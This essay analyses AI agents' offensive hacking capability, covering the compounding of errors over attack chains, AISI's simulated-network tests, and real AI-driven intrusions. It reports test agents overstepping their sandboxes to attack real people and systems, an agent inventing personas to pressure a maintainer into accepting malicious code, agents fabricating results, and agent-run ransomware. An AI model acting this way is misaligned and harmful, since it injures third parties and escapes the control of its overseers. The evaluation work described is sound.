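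That conclusion also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic and found that it didn't hold. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps opened a 48-step task. A second model did even worse. The main cause seems to have been the longer lists of numbers the models had to consult. These weren't agent tasks, and both models were small, but a longer intrusion also gives an agent more to keep track of. If the effect carries over, success rates from short tests will be too high to use as p in pⁿ.

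An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, so errors are not always independent. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns, then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason before answering largely avoided the problem, and in 2025 GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go, so the effect of earlier errors on later ones probably matters less now than it did.

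Ord's model also gives a rough estimate of how quickly an agent's chance of completing an attack could rise. METR had found that the length of task agents could do was doubling about every seven months, which is what would happen if the hazard rate halved every seven months. At that pace, an agent would take 21 months to go from 10 percent errors per step to 1.25 percent, which would raise its chance of completing a 32-step attack from 3 percent to 67 percent. If errors halved every three months, the same improvement would take nine months. Either rise would be steep, but slower than the overnight explosion that Ciancaglini thought possible.

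A jump within weeks requires something to change all at once, and a better scaffold could be that change. In the earlier example, allowing three tries per step cut the error rate from 30 percent to 2.7 percent. A programmer could add the retries in an afternoon, while the same reduction would take two years at the pace METR measured. Gaining a missing skill could also cause a jump, if skills really do arrive all at once.

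### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed dozens of examples. The GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues considered whether the scoring caused such jumps, since a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide gradual progress. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on many classification tasks.

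A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these sudden jumps came from how answers were scored. Their explanation uses pⁿ again, with the digits of an answer in place of the steps of an attack. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a five-digit answer exactly right with probability p⁵, which rises sharply even when p rises smoothly. When they scored the same GPT-3 answers by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth curves. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that counted only the model's top choice among several options.

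The researchers also found that small models that had seemed to score zero performed above chance when tested on more questions. Tests of attacks can likewise use too few runs to detect a low success rate. An agent with a 90 percent success rate per step has a 3 percent chance of completing 32 steps, so a tester who runs it ten times has about a 70 percent chance of seeing no complete attack and may report that the agent can't complete one.

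Schaeffer and colleagues said they weren't claiming that models cannot have emergent abilities, and later work has found jumps that better scoring does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two multiple-choice exams during training. On accuracy and on two continuous measures, performance began to rise sharply once a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several tasks, such as modular arithmetic, where the jump remains when the measure is changed.

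Some newer results suggest that both sides were partly right. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models of various sizes, with models of the same size differing only in their random starting point. They then tested whether the models could add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't, with few in between. The groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure. The proportion of models that had learned the skill changed gradually with size. A developer who trains one model of each size would see a jump, at a size that depends partly on luck.

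Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a language model when a skill appears suddenly. They used models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size. A given skill, such as continuing a repeated sequence, appeared abruptly at a different point in each training run, and on average earlier in larger models. It appeared as the model learned which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the skill.

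This is decent evidence that some skills arrive all at once, as the missing-skill model requires. But the models tested were tiny by current standards, and the skills were far simpler than working out which credentials open which machine. Broad averages are much more predictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between models' error in predicting text and their benchmark scores, across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. But an attack chain depends on its weakest skill, which an average can hide. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

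### Whether completion is the right measure

One reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that all-or-nothing scoring can be the right measure for cyberattacks. A company loses its data or files when an intruder finishes, and an extortionist who completes 31 of 32 steps may earn nothing. The jump in the score can then reflect a real jump in harm, even if the underlying skill improved smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that the choice of measure also depends on what it means to have mastered the task.

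The reply is right about attacks that gain the attacker nothing until the last step, but many attacks do gain something earlier. An intruder who gets halfway may already have stolen passwords that someone else will buy, and the victim has to pay for the investigation and clean-up either way. For a criminal who only sells access to networks, the chain ends much earlier, so the chance of completing it rises sooner. A single completion rate fits only one of these cases, but testers can cover them all by recording where each run stopped.

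The reply also doesn't settle whether the jump can be predicted. If harm depends on completion and completion depends on p, testers could predict the jump by measuring p, but they would need to measure it very precisely. Suppose they estimate that an agent succeeds at 95 percent of steps, give or take two points. The agent would complete a 32-step attack 10 percent of the time if the true rate were 93 percent, and 38 percent of the time if it were 97 percent. Even that much precision takes about 450 independent trials of single steps, and it assumes that all the steps are equally hard.

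## Tests on simulated company networks

Using an agent's success at single steps to predict whether it will complete an attack requires very precise measurements. A simpler test is to give the agent a whole simulated network and see how far it gets. Much of the public evidence from such tests comes from AISI's cyber ranges. AISI has measured hacking ability since 2023, first by questioning chatbots, then with capture-the-flag tasks, and more recently with ranges.

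### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The designers built in a route that works. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 steps, up from 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

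Step counts make partial runs look more complete than they are, because the later steps take longer. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (April 2026), the blogger Bowley reported from AISI's methodology paper that Opus 4.6 reached step 22 in its best run and step 11 in its worst. He estimated that the first 22 steps take a human about 6 hours, out of 14 for the whole range (AISI's post gives 20 hours). On his figures, an agent that stops at step 22 has completed 69 percent of the 32 steps but only about 43 percent of the work.

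Ten runs is also a small sample. If two equally able models completed three runs between them, one model would have completed all three about one time in five. The complete runs alone are therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6. The rise in the average is stronger evidence because it uses every run.

Mythos Preview was still completing more steps when it reached the token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget. Researchers from AISI and Irregular had already found in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that tests with small token budgets miss much of what recent models can do.

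AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview could not finish it, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is little evidence of how skilled it is with industrial systems.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview.

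The improvement from three runs to six could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished a range that the older one had failed to finish, so it was probably better. AISI concluded that notable jumps in ability can happen without a new model release. A test result therefore applies to one version of a model, and a later version with the same name may be considerably more capable.

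### Zero Energy

By December 2026, AISI had a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. This time AISI planted no route for the agent to find.

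*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a simulated company network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include protection software on the machines, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no login credentials. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no other guidance.

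AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November, succeeded in all 12 runs.

| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
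| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate could still be below 100 percent. A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would get twelve successes in a row about one time in twenty. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, however.

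AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools of their own. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges.

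That observation doesn't settle whether the ability is new, because agents could get through the earlier ranges by using known techniques on planted weaknesses. Older models might have shown some of the same behaviour if a range had required it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are better evidence that the ability is new, since that model faced the same network and never got through.

### Whether this was a jump

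Judging by its title, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats recent progress as a step change. The case for this is strong when it comes to completed attacks. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones. By November, two models were reliably getting through a network that AISI considers significantly harder, although it can't quantify the difference.

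Tests of single skills suggest steadier progress. Bowley noted in April that Mythos Preview was roughly on the existing trend in capture-the-flag tasks, and that several companies' models had been improving at them for more than a year. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. The average on Irregular's single-task challenges rose between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from 94 to 100 percent in simulated network attacks, and from 85 to 100 percent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But the success rate more than doubled on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, and rose from zero to 100 percent on Zero Energy.

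This is the pattern one would expect if small gains in reliability multiply along a chain. However, some of the apparent steadiness in the single-skill results may come from tests that were too easy to show a jump. A model that already scores 94 percent can gain at most six percentage points. On AISI's collection of single-skill tasks, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest on every attempt with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task. Each of those tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also found signs that capture-the-flag tasks were approaching saturation.

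On Zero Energy, the Astra models succeeded in every attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. These results don't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came, or how much harder a network the Astra models could have handled. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The timing of the jump also depends on when the tester stops the run. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to complete Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half the time, and reliable success would have appeared to start one model later.

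Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that sceptics also point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but led to no catastrophe after its launch. The benchmark results are a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was a leap by one company, but if two companies reached the same level within weeks, the field as a whole may still have jumped. The absence of a catastrophe is evidence about how people used GPT-5.5 rather than about what it could do.

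Most likely, the underlying skills improved quickly over several model versions, and completed attacks rose much more abruptly. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the change from consistent failure to consistent success took at most four months. A defender who revises plans once a year could have missed the change.

### What a complete run costs

In April 2026, Bowley argued that a human expert could complete The Last Ones more cheaply and reliably than Mythos Preview, and at least as quickly. He estimated that each Mythos Preview run cost $880. Since three of ten runs succeeded, he put the cost of each complete intrusion at $2,900 to $3,500. A human expert charging $125 to $190 an hour would cost $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours of work.

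The result depends heavily on his assumptions. With AISI's published figure of 20 hours instead of 14, the human would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the AI. Bowley's figure of $880 a run for Mythos Preview is also doubtful. He started from the $80 that Opus 4.6 had cost for a run of 100 million tokens, multiplied it by five because Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, and then more than doubled it because he expected the later steps to need more tokens. But AISI limited both models to 100 million tokens, so Mythos Preview could not have used more. If both models used a similar mix of cheap and expensive tokens, a run would have cost $400 and a success about $1,300, less than the human at either 14 or 20 hours.

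Even at $880 a run, the newer checkpoint's success rate of six in ten would have reduced the cost per success to under $1,500. Bowley's argument about cost was weak when he made it, and a better version of the same model soon made it outdated. His argument about speed was stronger. Opus 4.6's best run took about ten hours, so three or four such runs in a row would take longer than one expert would. However, an attacker could run them all at the same time.

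The December results are strong evidence against the argument. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Every completed run succeeded, so there were no failed runs to add to the cost. At Bowley's rates, $168 buys about an hour of an expert's time, and a human would surely need longer to take over a network with no planted attack route.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than AISI had allowed for the far easier network in April. Cost and time each fell by more than 60 percent from one Astra model to the next.

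The figures quoted most often in headlines are $50 and 5 hours 18 minutes, which come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. A typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Thesis9 also objects to coverage that compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, because building a network is a different task from breaking into it. The useful comparison would be between human and AI attackers.

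These prices cover only using the model. A real attacker would also have to find a target, set up the agent and deal with whatever went wrong.

### What the ranges leave out

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. With the safeguards on, the models refuse many requests, and other systems monitor for misuse. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for whole attacks can't be calculated directly from the refusal rate for single requests, because the requests in one attack are not independent. Still, someone with an ordinary account should not expect to repeat AISI's results. OpenAI offers a version with fewer refusals to approved security specialists and monitors its use. Safeguards affect who can use the models' hacking ability, but they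 would not protect anyone from an equally capable open-weight model, because its users could remove them.

The most important limit is probably the lack of human defenders. Zero Energy improved on the earlier ranges by including automated protection, but no person or AI responded to incidents. The test therefore can't show whether the agent would have avoided detection, kept its access after being noticed, or done any damage before being shut out. The median run took 15 hours, which would give a security team time to notice something, and GPT-6 Astra needed nearly two days. Evasion was also that model's weak point on Irregular's challenges. RAND, too, called for tests with active defenders.

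The first two ranges gave the agent network access at the start, so success on them is evidence only about the later stages of an attack. An attacker who already has access, or has bought it from someone else, needs to complete only those stages.

AISI had meant Zero Energy to test entry from outside as well, but a configuration mistake gave the agents more access to internal systems than it intended. They had no credentials, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed anyway, so the mistake doesn't explain why the newer models did better. However, it means that Zero Energy isn't a valid test of the first break-in. In the next version, AISI will test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately.

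It is also debatable how hardened Zero Energy was. Its software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had to turn off a standard Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. This may help explain why Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets, while AISI watched the same model get through a hardened network 11 times. The two organisations probably mean different things by "hardened".

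The definition matters for OpenAI's safety framework, which has two ways for a model to reach "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity. One is to devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out this level, and it later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's judgement.

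Zero Energy's size and simplicity could bias the result in either direction. It is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, no real users and none of the old systems that organisations forget to remove. An agent therefore has less to search and is less likely to get lost, but it also has fewer ways in, because it has nobody to deceive and no neglected server to exploit. A real network with five thousand employees might well be easier to enter but harder to navigate.

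The goal was also narrow, since the agent succeeded once it had administrative control of the research section. It did not have to choose which data to steal, get it out unnoticed or extract a payment, which is what most criminals break in to do.

Other conditions held the agents back. They had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download a tool. AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human directing the agent could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker. It calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for what these models can do on this network, but less obviously right for real companies, where a security team might stop an agent that would have succeeded on the range.

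### Test agents that attacked real systems

In the summer of 2026, agents in several cybersecurity tests attacked computers and people outside the tests. These unplanned attacks provide some evidence about targets that no tester designed.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*). This is probably the start-to-finish intrusion into an AI infrastructure platform that TechRadar described that summer. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was not involved, so the break-in did not require either of the models that later got through Zero Energy.

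Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. On 4 August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two independent testing organisations, including AISI, had found more cases in which models tried to compromise outside systems, sometimes successfully.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a task on two ranges. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

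These rates are hard to generalise. AISI had turned off the developers' filters and allowed internet access, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also overstepped when they had what they needed. The runs were also not independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind.

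RAND saw something similar when one model built on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. This matters for long attack chains because an agent that continues an unfinished attack has fewer steps left to get right. If a company cleans up only part of an intrusion, the next agent may be able to continue from what remains.

In the most serious case at AISI, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to vouch for the code and put pressure on the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. The other serious attempts also failed, and AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

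The agent also mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in the information it had gathered, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Such mistakes rarely show up on a sealed range, where nearly everything an agent can reach is part of the exercise. On the internet, an agent that can't tell its target from a bystander wastes effort and attracts attention. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI's security staff discovered them on 28 July.

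AISI has not determined whether the agent knew that its victims were real. At one point it reasoned that the website it was using was probably genuine, but it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. The answer matters a great deal for judging what the agent was willing to do, but less for judging what it could do, since its messages went to real people either way.

Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* mentions that some commentators wondered whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures were publicity stunts to show off powerful products. That suspicion, though understandable, doesn't fit AISI well, because AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and in its report it blamed its own monitoring and test design for part of what happened.

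The Hugging Face intrusion answers a common objection to the ranges by showing that success in a simulation has carried over to a working company's systems at least once. However, a real company is not necessarily well defended. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during tests that summer, and *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These cases show that agents can find and exploit ordinary security mistakes, but not that they can defeat strong defences.

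Bowley, who was sceptical about the AI results, pointed out that phishing, weak passwords and missing updates remain the biggest threats to most organisations. An agent that can exploit only these weaknesses would still have plenty of targets.

An alert person who could refuse the agent stopped its attempt on the software project, one of the few cases in which an agent faced such a person. Another member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI was not very reassured, because it judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

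## How much of real attacks agents have carried out

Between November 2025 and November 2026, investigators described at least seven real intrusions, or serious attempts, in which an AI agent did much of the attacker's work. Five were claimed to be firsts of some kind. In some cases people approved every important step, while in the latest one they apparently did nothing once the system was running. Outsiders can check only some of these accounts.

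### An espionage campaign with human approval

Anthropic detected the earliest of these campaigns in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), human operators picked roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude Code then studied the targets, found weaknesses, broke in, collected credentials, moved to other machines and sorted through the data it had copied. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

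A person stepped in at three points: before the agent went from studying a target to attacking it, before it used stolen credentials to move further in, and when deciding which data to take. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of a database theft, the agent worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Humans supplied roughly 3 to 5 percent of the working time in these examples, well below the 10 to 20 percent of total effort that Anthropic estimates for the campaign. Neither figure measures how much the attack depended on people, since an operator can call off an intrusion in a minute.

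Anthropic had an unusually good view of the AI's part in the campaign because it could examine the group's use of Claude directly. It inferred the human share from the pace, which reached several operations per second, and from how much more data Claude took in than it wrote out, as one would expect if Claude was analysing stolen files without explaining them to anybody. But Anthropic couldn't see anything the group did by hand outside Claude, so AI's share of the whole operation may have been lower than 80 to 90 percent.

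Claude also made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Testers had found the same weakness when they let agents judge their own work.

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised it for lacking transparency and for describing things attackers could already do with existing tools. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called the report a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who doubted that the attackers could get results from AI models that nobody else could. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried American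 senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

Beaumont's complaint about transparency is the most serious of these. Anthropic published none of the technical traces that other defenders could have used to look for the same intruders on their own networks, so nobody outside the company can check its estimate. The charge of marketing is less convincing, because Anthropic was describing spies who used its own product, which kept making mistakes. Tentler's doubt was reasonable in 2025 but is harder to defend now, because attackers using other models got comparable results within a year.

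Trend Micro found that a group compromised six government bodies in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, with support from an agent at every stage from initial access to lateral movement. Leaked conversations with the AI revealed the details. The word "support" suggests that people were still in charge.

### Agents that took over after the break-in

In the second quarter of 2026, investigators from Google's Mandiant looked into a theft of thousands of credentials that took less than six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker, probably a criminal after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled a group of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents searched for credentials, collected them and fixed technical problems without an operator.

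ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the agents in the same case also compromised the cloud system. SiliconANGLE's account is more specific about the order of events, and if it is right, a human gained the initial access. The agents also followed playbooks prepared in advance, so they had to do little planning across many steps, which was where agents were weakest in tests. The six hours show impressive speed but are little evidence of how autonomously the agents worked.

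Sysdig recorded a similar division of labour on 10 May 2026. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who entered an exposed server through a known flaw, took cloud credentials from it, used them to get a key to a second machine, and copied an internal database from there. Clark attributes the activity after the break-in to a language-model agent. He is most confident about the last step, copying the database, which took less than two minutes. He does not identify the attacker or explain how the attacker chose that server.

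Sysdig could see the commands but not whatever was producing them. Any script can run fast, so Clark asked whether somebody had written the commands beforehand or whether a model was composing them as it went along. He found four signs of a model:

- The intruder requested database tables by name without having seen any evidence of what kind of database it was.
- A stray note in Chinese, meaning roughly "see what else we can do", appeared among the commands.
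- The commands arranged their output in a way that suits a program better than a human reader.
- Later commands used values that earlier ones had only just turned up.

Clark concedes that a well-made human script could have any one of the formatting habits he lists, and he relies on the combination. Together the signs make a fixed script unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that no person was involved. Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but his timeline runs for 69 minutes, 62 of them between the first search for credentials on the server and the first use of one. He thinks the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another during that gap, which a person may well have done by hand.

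*AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own* (Alger, 2026) reported that AI had driven the attack entirely. Clark had claimed less, calling it the first agent-driven intrusion his own team had captured. He said, "We are watching attackers replace their scripts with AI."

### One instruction and no way in

Three days before that intrusion, a Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai gave a task to an agent running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As far as the surviving log shows, the hacker then left the agent alone, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which analysed the log. The agent found 84 servers running a particular product and tried a published attack, which failed because the target's settings did not allow it.

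The agent judged that the product wasn't worth more time. It compared how widely people used ten product families, looked up recent published attacks, and chose a second product with about 25,000 installations in China. It sampled about a hundred of these, probed about forty and found three running a vulnerable version. None of the three had the unprotected entry point that the attack required, and neither did the fifty or more others that the agent scanned before the log ends.

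The agent gave up on a poor route and looked for a better one, which Deng and colleagues had found agents to be bad at. But its attack failed. The same hacker, working by hand in separate campaigns, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on eleven servers.

Unit 42 concluded that the agent's workflow confirmed it could carry out an attack autonomously from start to finish. This goes too far, because the agent never broke into a system, so its log contains no evidence about any later stage. Unit 42's argument that the attempt failed narrowly is more convincing, since the same attack would have worked on targets with weaker settings.

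Unit 42 wrote that it could not recover any input from the operator after the first instruction in that session. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* goes further and says that the operator sent one instruction and walked away. The operator did send the agent at least one other command at some point. In response, the agent opened a file server in the operator's home directory, which exposed the attack tools, target lists and logs to the internet. Unit 42 knows about the campaign because of this mistake.

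### JADEPUFFER

Sysdig's second case is the extortion operation whose ransom note Aaron Walton of Expel found questionable. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls it the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", meaning an extortion operation that a language model runs from start to finish.

The agent entered an exposed server through a known flaw, searched it for credentials, probed the internal network and set up a lasting way back in. It then attacked its real target, a separate production server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases. Sysdig's researchers could follow the attack because the agent worked through the first server, where they captured its commands.

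The agent handled the extortion badly. It generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and did not save or send it, so Clark concluded that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had already copied the databases elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin documentation, but it is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark could not tell whether the model had reproduced the address from its training data or the operator controlled the wallet.

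Clark's best evidence that the intruder was an agent is how quickly it fixed a failed login. It tested two possible causes and sent a 15-line correction, all within 31 seconds, and the next login worked. Clark points out that a human would need much longer to diagnose the error and write the fix. A human who pasted the error message into a chatbot and copied back the reply might just manage it once, but could hardly do the same for more than 600 separate pieces of code in a short time. The code was also full of comments explaining each action, which models routinely write but people rarely add to throwaway commands.

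The intruder also acted on planted text, as in Palisade's honeypot test, but a person could have done the same. Clark counts the payment address as a fourth line of evidence, although he says it fits either explanation.

The operator had more to do than the first headlines suggested. The agent logged in to the production server with an administrator's password of unknown origin, according to Clark's report. The following week, Clark qualified the "no human" story in an interview, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. Drawing on Sysdig's caveats, Silicon Canals lists three jobs that a human apparently still had to do: choose the victim, set up the infrastructure and get the database credentials from an earlier break-in. If so, the agent never had to get into the most important server on its own. Brandefense (2026), another security company,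 noted in the autumn that the case still depended on a single vendor's report.

### Government networks in Taiwan and Thailand

From 1 to 4 July 2026, an attacker used up to eight agents at a time against the Taiwanese government. The Israeli security company Dream recovered an archive of the operation and published its findings on 12 August. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the agents started from one government website, mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The operation also reached the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies.

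The agents decided which systems to map, which published techniques to try and when to expand to new organisations. Some of this work failed. For example, they reviewed samples of code for flaws, but none of their findings led to a confirmed break-in. The successful break-ins relied on weak passwords and badly configured systems. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told TechRadar that the agents ran the intrusion from start to finish but "invented nothing new to run it with".

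Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, called the operation "near-autonomous rather than completely independent". Humans had chosen the targets, set the objectives and assembled the system. Tenable agrees with Surace's description but does not explain who or what launched the attack's twelve waves. This matters because a person who launched each wave would have had a dozen chances to redirect the agents.

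OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* reports that the operator wrote in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but that Dream did not name a group. Tenable thinks a contractor close to the Chinese state or a patriotic volunteer is slightly more likely to be responsible than the state itself, and it also considered a false flag.

Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the incident on 13 August. Most of the other cases lack such confirmation. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that the ministry's monitoring units had noticed the unusual activity in July. However, a victim can confirm a break-in much more easily than it can confirm how little the human operator did. The estimate of autonomy still comes from Dream's reading of the archive.

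Days after the Taiwan operation, another agent was exploring the network of Thailand's finance ministry. The security company Hunt.io found the operator's files in three exposed directories between 9 and 13 July. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* describes an attack that the agent "largely" drove and that compromised several ministry systems. A second Hunt.io investigation, *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, describes a campaign in which AI organised the work, but the break-ins still relied on conventional scripts, leaked credentials and published attack code.

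### A system with no human in the loop

On 16 November 2026, Google reported an attack system that its researchers named exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system as several agents that together study newly published software fixes, work out which flaws the fixes repair, write attacks on those flaws and launch them. According to Google, no human takes part at any stage.

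From comments in the code, Google inferred that the operators speak Russian, but it named no group or state. Its evidence about victims comes from data on a server the attackers used, which pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Somebody must have built the system, and the focus on one country suggests that somebody also gave it limits or a list of targets. But there is no sign of the approvals that the 2025 espionage group gave at every important step.

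It is less clear how far the agents went after breaking in. Google claims that attackers fully automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities for the first time. Investigators also found scripts for exploring internal networks and guessing passwords, but Otto doesn't report that the agents ran them. The case is strong evidence that attackers can automate everything up to initial access, but weaker evidence that they can automate the later stages.

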